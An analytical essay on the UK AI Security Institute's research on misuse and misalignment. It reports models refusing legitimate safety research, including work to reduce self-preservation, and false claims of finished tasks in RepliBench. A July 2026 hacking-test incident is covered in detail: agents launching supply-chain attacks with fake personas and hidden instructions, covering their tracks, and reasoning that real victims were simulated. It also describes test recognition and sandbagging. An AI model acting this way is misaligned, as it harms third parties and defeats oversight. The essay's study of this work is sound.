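AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, a blog post of 11 March 2025, advertised jobs on three technical teams. The Safeguards Analysis team was to counter misuse, and the Control and Alignment teams were to counter loss of control. The post appeared less than four weeks after a press release that mentioned only things people do with AI, not dangers from the models themselves.

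The post also explains why misuse and loss of control need different teams. Safeguards against harmful users may fail against a model that deliberately tries to get around them. Control research prepares for such a model, for example by having a second AI system monitor the first and having people check what the second one flags. AISI expected these methods to stop working once models became too capable for human auditors to follow what they were doing, so it also wanted research on making models pursue the right aims.

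The March post presented the institute's new grant scheme, the Challenge Fund, as a response to the whole gap between capabilities and protections, including loss of control. That same month, AISI's *Grants*, the page for applicants, gave "cyber-attacks and AI misuse" as examples of suitable fields, so someone who read only that page would have thought the institute was funding research on misuse.

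AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, is a fuller plan that names six areas of risk: hacking, dual-use science (scientific skill that could also help someone make a weapon), other crime, autonomous systems, the resilience of society, and AI's influence on people. The first three are about misuse. The fourth covers both misuse that escalates out of control and systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight.

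Under autonomous systems, however, the institute said it expected to "research the extent to which models are misaligned". It planned to test models' propensity for self-preservation, subverting controls and attempting to cause catastrophic harm. On this point, the first research agenda after the renaming went further than the 2023 founding paper, which had mostly described measuring abilities.

The agenda also named two behaviours the institute wanted to study. One was research sabotage, in which a model secretly does bad work when people use it to study AI safety. The other was sandbagging, in which a model might misbehave too rarely for a small test to catch, wait to misbehave until a date when testing is probably over, or perform badly whenever it recognises a test.

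By the end of 2025 the institute had published work on sabotage, sandbagging and control, which can be compared with these plans and with its August 2024 programme on loss of control. Its blog archive has no separate posts on some narrower items, such as tests of whether models can pass each other hidden messages. AISI warned that it could not publish the full scope of its work, and it left out the details of its research on dual-use science. That research concerns misuse, so the public record may understate how much misuse work the institute does.

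### Could a model copy itself?

AISI's *RepliBench*, released on 22 April 2025, measures the skills a model would need to spread across the internet without human help. The designers adapted a method from safety engineering called fault tree analysis, which starts from a failure and works back to everything that has to happen first. They arrived at four skills and divided these into 20 families of tasks. (The announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in one place and 86 in another.)

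| Skill | Example of a task | How models did in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting money and computing power | Open an account with a cloud provider | Good at renting computers, but failed identity checks |
| Getting hold of its own weights | Copy a model's weights past security measures | Struggled with the more realistic defences |
| Installing copies | Set up copies on a network that can copy themselves again | Struggled |
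| Staying in place | Build a system for directing many machines at once | Struggled |

AISI reasoned that a model probably can't replicate by itself if it can't do all of these tasks. But passing every task separately doesn't show that a model can replicate, because it could still fail to combine them.

The best of the seven models scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when the testers used only the hardest versions. As in the joint hacking tests of 2024, a model received credit if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model that succeeded 7 per cent of the time would therefore reach 50 per cent, if its attempts were independent.

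The institute explained why it built the test, which makes these results easier to interpret than most results on autonomy. It cited research in which models tried to disable oversight or copy themselves out of human control, and concluded that the main thing preventing this in the real world might be a lack of ability rather than motivation. It also mentioned spam and cyberattacks as possible consequences, but its main concern was a model escaping its operators.

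RepliBench is still a capability test, but the testers noticed some behaviour they hadn't asked for. Some models claimed to have finished tasks when they had taken no action, and others left out steps that seemed unethical or refused to continue after identifying the environment as simulated.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems, includes later results in a chapter on loss of control. On 11 of the RepliBench evaluations, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. A model with an independent 60 per cent chance of passing each of the four stages would complete them all in about 13 per cent of attempts (0.6⁴). Real attempts would probably succeed less often, because models were still weaker at the later stages and would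 have to avoid detection throughout.

The report also covers software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. The best models almost never completed them in late 2023, but succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time by mid-2025. As these scores rise, the institute's 2024 argument that capability tests were enough for the time being becomes weaker, and it becomes more important to know what models would do with their abilities.

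The institute searched more than 2,700 records of its own past tests for signs of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. It found no case in which a model wrote that it intended to underperform, though a few models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. The institute acknowledged that its search would miss a model that sandbagged without writing about it.

The institute continued to publish work on autonomy in 2026. In March it released SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of the closed environments used to test them. In April it reported that an agent inside one such environment had identified the institute by name, identified one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of its research.

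### Would a model sabotage safety research?

The institute published its first test for misalignment in November 2025. *Investigating models for misalignment* covered three Anthropic models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) gives the detailed results and adds OpenAI's GPT-5.

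They placed each model in the role of a research assistant inside an AI company. Companies already use models for this kind of work, and the role would give a model opportunities to protect itself or its successors. It could, for instance, plant a bug in a monitoring system or spoil the data for training a later model.

The testers built each scenario from four choices:

- **Purpose.** The research might aim to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, or just to improve its mathematics.
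- **Method.** The assistant might write training data, summarise experiments or choose between monitoring systems.
- **Threat.** The model under study might be the assistant itself or a different one.
- **Supervision.** The assistant might work alone or with a human user.

In one combination, Opus 4.5 would have to write training examples to make a model with its own name less protective of itself. It could do the job properly, refuse openly, or sabotage the work by handing over examples that looked right but wouldn't work.

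In these conversations, another copy of Sonnet 4.5 played the user and invented the results of every command the assistant ran. In most scenarios, this copy had instructions to convince the assistant that the task was against the assistant's interests and get it to sabotage the work secretly. If the assistant refused or mentioned a test, the copy could return to an earlier point and try a different approach. This was still a propensity test because nobody instructed the assistant to do harm, although the testers were tempting it to.

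An automated grader flagged a small share of the conversations as sabotage. People reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms, mostly cases where the model had a reasonable explanation for not doing the best possible job. Souly and colleagues thought the models had occasionally misunderstood the scenario. They confirmed no sabotage in any of the four models, but could not completely rule it out.

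They did find that Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with research. Opus 4.1 refused much less, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. Refusals depended most on the purpose of the research. The reasons given included that self-preservation is valid in certain circumstances, that a model should be free to report wrongdoing, that the model should not take part in its own training, and that a change to a product needed human approval. The overall refusal rate did not depend on whether the research threatened the assistant itself.

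The models also refused to help outside the tests. Sonnet 4.5 refused to format some text for an institute researcher because the text described the sabotage scenarios. In another project, Sonnet 4.5 began to cooperate after a researcher wrote a list of questions and answers explaining why the work was important. The early version of Opus 4.5 refused even with the list.

An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, because the researcher knows about it and can give the job to someone else. It can even be a sign of good behaviour, as when a model insists that people approve changes to its own training. But a model that refuses to help researchers reduce its self-preservation is resisting correction, which is one of the things people worried about loss of control fear. The refusals are therefore evidence about misalignment, even though the headline finding was that no model committed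 sabotage.

### What a finding of nothing can show

The institute repeated the exercise with newer models and a larger set of 297 scenarios. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published on 27 April 2026, covers pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The testers again found no cases where a model started sabotage on its own. The two newest models almost never refused.

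Suppose the testers ran each of the 297 scenarios once with a given model and would notice any sabotage. If the model sabotaged 1 per cent of such tasks, the chance of seeing no sabotage would be 0.99²⁹⁷, or about 5 per cent. A clean result is therefore fairly good evidence that the model's rate in these scenarios is below 1 per cent. A rate just below that could still mean thousands of cases at a company that gives a model a million tasks.

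The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would at work. Imagine a model that sabotages 5 per cent of the tasks it believes are real and none of those it suspects are tests. If it is suspicious in 90 per cent of the scenarios, its rate in the test is 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5 per cent, and the testers would see nothing about 23 per cent of the time. If it is always suspicious, they will never see anything, however many scenarios they run. (These figures are invented.)

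The testers tried to measure how much the models suspected they were being tested. In the first study, the early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7 per cent of cases without a reasoning step and in 17.1 per cent with one. For Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the testers couldn't read its reasoning, so its result is weaker evidence than the other models' results.

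A model can also be suspicious without writing it down, so Souly and colleagues asked the three Anthropic models directly. They took records of the institute's own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and had the models do similar tasks in the simulated setting. The best model could tell the real records from the simulated ones only 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The simulation was therefore convincing, but the models could reliably pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were much higher than in everyday programming.

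Souly and colleagues argue that this may be less of a problem than it seems. If researchers at AI companies gave models equally sensitive tasks, the models might suspect a test there too, and would then behave as they had in the scenarios. This argument holds only if the real tasks resemble the invented ones. It also doesn't apply to a model that waits to misbehave until it sees something the test never includes, such as proof that nobody is watching.

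The two studies provide some evidence that these models do not readily sabotage safety research. They provide very little evidence about how a model that is patient and good at recognising tests would behave. They also do not cover other forms of misalignment, such as sabotage of ordinary software.

### Sabotage that another model began

The April 2026 study added a test that avoids part of this difficulty. The testers used a separate model to write the opening of a sabotage attempt, including the reasoning behind it. They cut the record off partway through and presented it to the model under test as its own earlier work. The model under test could then expose the problem and correct it, or continue the sabotage.

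| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

The testers also compared the models' private reasoning with what the models told the user. When Mythos Preview continued an attempt whose earlier record included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work as harmless in 65 per cent of cases. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did so in 5 to 8 per cent. AISI did not know the cause.

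This design falls between a test of ability and a test of propensity. The record shows that the model has already begun to do harm, but nobody orders it to. This could happen when several models share a job and one inherits another's work. It is less clear whether a model that continues sabotage is also more likely to start it, and AISI was still studying this. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 had equally clean results in the main scenarios, but the test shows that they can behave quite differently under other conditions.

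### Paying for alignment research

The institute also launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund outside research on misalignment, with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applicants competed in the first round, and 60 projects won grants.

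The winners included LawZero, a nonprofit designing an AI system with little capacity to act on its own, and economists who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. None of this is government testing, but it strongly suggests that the institute remained interested in the subject after it dropped "safety" from its name.

The institute justified the programme in terms of security. In *Our priority research areas*, AISI asks how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. The continuity reading predicts almost exactly this combination of misalignment research and a security rationale.

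The £27 million overstates the government's own commitment, because much of it came from elsewhere. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic also contributed. The institute tests both companies' models, so this funding goes against the separation between evaluators and industry partners that Khlaaf had argued for in 2025.

In February 2026 the institute said that applications for the programme's next round would open that summer. It later wrote in *The Alignment Project*, without giving a reason, that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

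### The count

UK AISI's blog archive lists 72 posts published after the renaming, the latest from 26 October 2026. One more, from 23 November, appears only in UK AISI's list of its red team's work. Sorted by the same rule as before, these 73 posts break down as follows.

| Class | Before the renaming | Rest of 2025 | 2026 | Total since renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 5 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
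| Autonomy | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Misalignment | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Oversight | 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Other | 18 | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Total | 25 | 31 | 42 | 73 |
| *Foreign-model evaluations* | 0 known | 0 known | 2 | 2 |

After the renaming, the share of the institute's posts about misuse rose from 20 to 23 per cent, and the share about misalignment or oversight rose from 4 to 22 per cent. Most of the oversight posts are about control, including ways to monitor models and detect sandbagging. The institute also published more often, so posts on misuse appeared about twice as frequently as before.

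Five of the eight posts under misalignment report research on how models behave: the two sabotage studies, the July 2026 study of cheating, a study of how a model's surroundings affect whether it acts against its user's intentions, and a September 2026 simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unapproved attacks. The other three are the announcement of the 60 grants, the report on the institute's own testing incident of July 2026, and an October investigation of that incident. A stricter count would include only the five research posts, while a broader one could add to the eight two posts now in the last class, on whether models flatter their users and whether they admit to being AI, for a total of ten.

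The misuse figure is equally debatable. It would rise to 21, or 29 per cent of the total, if it included the study of persuasion, two posts on using AI to defend computer systems, and one on how much computing power hacking tests need. But that broader definition would also count two earlier posts, on methods for testing scientific knowledge, as misuse work, raising the share from before the renaming to 28 per cent. Under either definition, misuse kept roughly its old share of published work, while published work on misalignment grew from nothing.

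### Hacking, fraud and child abuse material

Kyle had said in February that the institute's work would not change, but its director, Beaumont (2025), wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that it had moved to a "clearer, more focused remit", which its new name reflected. The more focused remit presumably leaves something out, most likely bias rather than misalignment, because Beaumont's list of the year's achievements includes tests for alignment, self-replication and sandbagging.

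The institute's publications include work on criminal misuse, the subject of a team that the government announced with the new name. The institute published a post in 2025 on how AI might enable future crimes, another that December on preventing AI-generated child abuse material, and a method in early 2026 for measuring how models could assist fraud and cybercrime. It had not devoted a post to any of these subjects before the renaming.

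The research agenda describes one method in which the team wrote questions seeking help with crime, such as how to embezzle from a company without alerting its auditors, and reworded them to produce a large collection. A language model then sorted each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. The institute called the result a measure of models' "propensity to comply" with criminal requests, so the word "propensity" in its documents does not always mean that a test concerns misalignment.

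Hacking has become the most prominent subject. Six of the ten misuse posts from 2026 measure models' hacking ability, compared with none of the seven from the rest of 2025. Two of the six cover only the hacking ability of leading American models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack later used to test Kimi K3. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

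The second report, on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, followed on 30 April. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the model solved 71.4 per cent of the expert-level challenges. The software developer Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5's hacking ability was a more immediate concern because the public could already use it, unlike Mythos. In July, UK AISI and CAISI assessed Kimi K3, again only for hacking.

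Models were improving at hacking unusually fast. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months by February 2026, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Over a year, the slower rate would make tasks almost three times as long, and the faster rate almost six times. The institute described the two models' results as some of the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing. Given this progress, an institute with any mandate that included hacking would probably have published more about it that spring.

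The institute's reports named after Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 cover only hacking, but it tested both models for other behavior too. It ran Mythos Preview through its sabotage scenarios and published those results the same month in a separate post. GPT-5.5 was one of the five models in the study of cheating.

The misalignment tests cover a narrower range of companies. Seven of the eight models in the two sabotage studies are Anthropic's, and none is from Google or a Chinese developer. Anthropic gave the testers early access and, in the first study, let them read its models' full reasoning, which they could not do with GPT-5. Hacking tests need much less cooperation from developers, because a tester can see whether an attack worked without reading the model's reasoning.

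## What did the UK testing incident of July 2026 show?

In late July 2026, AI agents in a hacking test at the UK institute tried to attack people who had nothing to do with the test, though nobody had told them to. The institute had designed the test to measure misuse, meaning what a criminal could do with the models, but it produced some of the strongest public evidence of misalignment so far.

### A hacking test with the internet on

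The testers wanted to compare a new cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, with one already in use. They ran seven models on the two ranges, 122 runs in all, and each agent had to break in and find a protected piece of data. The agents worked alone inside virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, two decisions made the incident possible. The testers gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity. Both decisions make sense in a test for misuse. A human attacker can use the internet, an agent needs it to download tools, and a filter would hide what the model can do. AISI normally ran hacking tests this way, although it already had finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

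### Ten runs out of 122

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Separate actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with a product to reach its users. It proposed a malicious change to a public software project, then invented several online personas and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also left hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. When someone publicly challenged the change, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

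The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It added that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 per cent. These rates are less reliable than they look because the runs were not independent. One agent publicly offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and posted instructions for using accounts it had set up, which later agents found and used. Some of the nine runs may therefore have gone wrong because an earlier one had.

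### Rules that nobody had written down

The institute accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear unsolvable to the agent within the permitted scope. According to the technical report, as quoted by the legal news service Out-Law, nobody had "explicitly told" the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI explained that it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. The testers were therefore relying on the models' good behaviour in a test where other protections had been deliberately removed.

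The mistake in the instructions can't explain every run, because in some the agent had all it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside it. The lack of an explicit prohibition is a more serious alternative explanation. A human security tester would know without being told that a contract to attack one network doesn't cover deceiving a stranger, but the models might have stopped if told. The institute tested this in later experiments.

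### Stopping and restarting

The institute's security team noticed the problem on the morning of 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour the team had ended every run and isolated the machines, but the activity had begun on 25 July and gone on for up to three days. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had built a monitor to watch this evaluation as it ran.

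The institute also cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models and told GitHub, the code-sharing site where much of the activity happened. It then searched old test records for earlier cases and had scanned around 40,000 by the August disclosure, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk tests and announced on 1 October that they were resuming. Its blog index describes that day's post as an update on its security changes "and the work that remains". The August report had promised that staff would have to justify internet access case by case, that monitors could block an agent mid-run, and that someone would check whether each task was solvable. These are all security measures, which would limit the damage from a misaligned model without making it better aligned.

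The institute may also have lost some access because of the incident. Anthropic paused some outside hacking tests, and in September it kept its newer Mythos 5.1 out of the institute's pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The gap was short, as the institute was publishing results on Mythos 5.1 by late October. But a government tester without legal powers can examine an unreleased model only if the developer agrees.

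### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

On 28 September the institute published a new test based on the incident. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 scenarios written by a language model. In each, an agent has a hard hacking challenge with a defined target, earlier attempts have failed, and the internet seems to be available by chance. A second model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulates the result of every command, so the agent can try to attack an outside party without reaching any real system.

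GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside software project in 29 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5, which the testers ran on fewer scenarios, never did. The prompts didn't suggest such an attack. The test measured the models' propensity to sabotage, without the coaxing that the institute had used in most of its earlier sabotage scenarios.

Souly and colleagues then tested whether adding the missing prohibition would reduce the misbehaviour. They took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most in early trials and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The most severe behaviour fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. So vague instructions account for a large part of the problem, at least for this model. But the remaining 8 per cent is still a high rate when the instructions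 set an explicit limit.

In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked its operator for permission in 82 per cent of runs. It always got the same automatic reply, telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs it treated that reply as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The two older models never asked. Asking is good behaviour, but it provides little protection if the agent treats an automatic reply as approval.

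The main weakness of the study is that GPT-6 Astra often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason for going ahead. If it attacked only because it thought the targets weren't real, the simulation overstates the danger. Souly and colleagues doubted that this fully explained the attacks. The model also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and some of the flaws it claimed to find in the simulation didn't exist. It once called a string of text fake because it had 63 characters, when it actually had the correct 64.

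### Replaying the worst run

The institute published its fullest study of the incident on 23 October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake. During the attack, the model had called its targets "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had good reason to believe that, the incident would reveal more about a confusing test than about the model.

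When a task outgrows a model's working memory, agent software has the model write a summary and continue from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced the misleading words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was not an authorised target.

They let the model continue its task from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, with simulated results, and classified what it did. Separately, they asked the model direct questions from the same summaries, such as whether an attack would harm a real person. They ran the task 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, for a total of 225 runs per model.

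Mythos 5 needed about four clarifications before it usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Its behaviour did not change, however, and with all 16 clarifications in place it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", which also told the model to undo what it had already done, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Other models showed the same gap between words and actions. Six of the seven in the main comparison (Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5) frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they said that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked. A wider group of ten models continued the attack in 42 per cent of 2,250 runs, counting preparations as well as completed steps. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these results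 because it too often suspected it was in a simulation.

The size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The replay also starts in the middle of an attack that Mythos 5 had begun, so it doesn't show whether the other models would have started the attack themselves.

The results also don't establish that the models knew they were hurting somebody and attacked anyway. The answers and the attacks came from separate copies of the same situation, and a model working on a task may never consider the question that a researcher puts to its copy. When models attacked, they explicitly reasoned about real harm in only 11 to 57 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Much of the time, then, the failure looks more like carelessness than a decision to cause harm. The victim is harmed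 either way, but a developer might fix the two problems differently.

### Did Mythos 5 talk itself into it?

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning biased towards whatever conclusion lets the task continue. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model did. The most common was that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such a file. Mythos 5 also sometimes argued that dates in 2026 proved the world was artificial, even though it was released in June 2026.

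Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of bias than it may seem, because the maintainer was real and a model could reach that conclusion using only valid arguments.

A follow-up experiment is more convincing. In the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, the researchers questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. Its answers described the maintainer as simulated more often as the attack went on, although most of the evidence pointed the other way. An AI grader judged that the new information pointed away from any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs, towards one in a single run, and neither way in six.

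This matters for oversight because companies often monitor agents by having another model read their reasoning. If the reasoning sincerely describes a real victim as a character in a game, the monitor may not flag it. Anthropic thought its own monitor would probably have missed one of the company's incidents for this reason. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect the behavior arose because training rewarded finishing tasks, but they had no information about how Anthropic trained the model.

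### Would other models start an attack?

To find out whether models would begin such an attack themselves, the institute ran eight of them through the 100 scenarios from September.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
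| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score for different reasons. Opus 5.5 usually decided an attack was wrong or not allowed, while GPT-5.5 usually decided it wouldn't work. A more capable model that judged attacks as GPT-5.5 did might score much higher, and the later OpenAI models did. Opus 4.8's score is probably too low because the model ran out of working memory in 153 of 200 runs.

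Suspicion of a test can distort these numbers in either direction. A model that treats its victims as simulated may attack more freely than it would against real ones, which makes it look worse than it is. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its results were fabricated. A model that treats the run as an alignment test may behave better than usual. Mythos 5 mentioned that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs, but the newer Anthropic models, which had the lowest attack rates, mentioned it much more often.

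### Where Anthropic disagrees

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) on the same day as the institute published its own assessment. The two agree on most of the facts. Anthropic gives the same count of nine runs in 43 and confirms that the institute had deliberately switched on internet access. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had already blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The institute reached much the same view in its investigation.

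If anything, the company used harsher language than the institute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the company called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". In its August report, the institute had referred to "potentially deceptive behaviours" and said it was unclear when the agent understood that its actions were real.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports disagreement over whether newer Anthropic models did better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. The institute's position is more cautious. Järviniemi and colleagues reported the fall from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to almost nothing for its successors, but said they could not confidently attribute it to better alignment, because the successors were also much better at recognising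 an alignment test.

The published numbers support that caution. eWeek reported in September that an Anthropic assessment found severely harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 per cent with Mythos 5. Both organisations measured a large improvement, but their rates for Mythos 5.1 were far apart, at about 30 per cent and 0.3 per cent. They used different scenarios and probably different definitions, so the gap doesn't mean that either made a mistake, but it does show that 0.3 per cent shouldn't be taken as the rate at which Mythos 5.1 would misbehave in general.

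The two analyses were also not fully independent. The teams shared their findings as they worked. The institute ran its simulations on a version of Petri, a testing tool that Anthropic had published, and used an Anthropic model both to simulate the environment and to classify the results. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in believing that its training fixed the problem, and the institute had made mistakes that would be easier to excuse if the model had behaved badly. METR, an independent evaluator, was to review the records separately.

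### Did the institute have the staff and the licence?

On the continuity reading, the response proves that the institute could still investigate misalignment. The evidence that it still had the staff to do so is good. The new test appeared within eight weeks of the first disclosure, and the full investigation less than four weeks later. Souly and Kirk, who worked on both, had also written the institute's earlier study of whether models would sabotage safety research. If the institute had given up the subject, it would have needed to hire people before doing this work.

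The institute evidently had permission too. It named the companies and the models, published unflattering numbers about both leading American developers, and presented the work as part of its job. In its post introducing the October investigation, AISI (2026) said the question mattered beyond testing because people increasingly let models carry out long tasks unsupervised. OpenAI had given the testers access to GPT-6 Astra's full reasoning and used results from an early version of the test in its own safety report.

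Embarrassment alone could explain the October study of the incident, whatever the institute's priorities. It explains the September test less well, because that test examined a new model from a company responsible for only one of the ten bad runs. But by September similar incidents had come to light at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, so the subject was hard to avoid.

### Did it find the problem by accident?

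Those who think security framing narrowed evaluation can point out that the institute wasn't looking for misalignment. The test was about hacking, the alarm came from network security, and no published test had examined whether Mythos 5 was misaligned. Without the Tor traffic, the testers might have recorded how many challenges the agents solved and moved on. They might also have found the attack later in the records, but by then the agents could have done more harm.

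On 21 July, four days before the incident began, AISI published its study of cheating in hacking tests, which included an agent that tried to reach AISI's own systems from outside. The people who planned the July exercise therefore had reason to expect agents to go out of bounds, but they still left internet access open without a dedicated monitor. AISI admitted that it had once judged this risk acceptable and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

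The institute was still studying misalignment, as its cheating study shows, but its specialists' findings had not yet changed how their colleagues ran tests for misuse. That is a different problem from narrowing evaluation to misuse. Security framing may have contributed by keeping the planners' attention on attackers, but the staff's handling of the blocked websites in 2024 suggests that the problem began before the institute's change of name.

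Finding something by accident is also weak evidence about priorities, because the July incident involved a real maintainer and fake accounts that actually existed, which a planned test could not have included. No responsible tester would let an agent interact with strangers to see whether it would deceive them. A planned test therefore has to be a simulation, and models are increasingly able to detect simulations.

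### What the remark about risk concedes

AISI wrote in its August report that the incident and those at OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to "a shift in the risk landscape". It said that harm might come from people who deliberately misuse public models, but also from capable agents that exceed their authority inside a research laboratory or another setting with special access.

The word "shift" gives some support to the view that security framing narrowed evaluation. It implies that misuse of public models was the familiar danger and unintended action by agents a new one, although loss of control had been in the institute's mandate since 2023. The same report describes goal-directed deception as largely theoretical until recently. AISI said that the behaviour was more severe than it had anticipated, and anyone who had treated such deception as an equal priority all along would hardly have been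 surprised.

The incident gives stronger support to the continuity reading. AISI, despite having "security" in its name, publicly listed unintended action by AI agents alongside misuse as a source of harm, and said that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". It needed no change in its mandate to say so. The word "shift" also has an innocent explanation, which is that the models of 2024 were too weak to keep up a campaign against a stranger for days, whatever their tendencies.

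## Did the security framing cause the difference between the two institutes?

Both governments took up security language in 2025. Since its renaming, the UK institute has published five studies of how models behave when nobody tells them to do harm, but the US center has published no test of that kind. The British studies show that security framing does not always stop an institute from testing for misalignment.

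Security framing could still make tests for misalignment less common without preventing all of them. It may have discouraged them in both countries, with some other factor outweighing its effect in Britain.

Among other differences, the two governments meant different things by security. Britain put the word in its institute's name, and its minister warned about the models themselves. The American center has never had the word in its name, and its security language is in its list of duties, next to instructions about foreign rivals and foreign regulation.

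| | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Published plan for work on loss of control before the renaming | Yes | No |
| Minister's warning about the models themselves in the month of the renaming | Yes | No |
| Annual budget | About eight times the American one | $10 million |
| Permanent director in autumn 2026 | Yes | No |
| Published studies of misaligned behaviour since the renaming | 5 | 0 |

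A simple comparison can't identify the cause, because there are only two institutes and they differ in at least four ways. It helps to ask how the framing could have affected the work, and whether there is any sign that it did.

### How security language could narrow the tests

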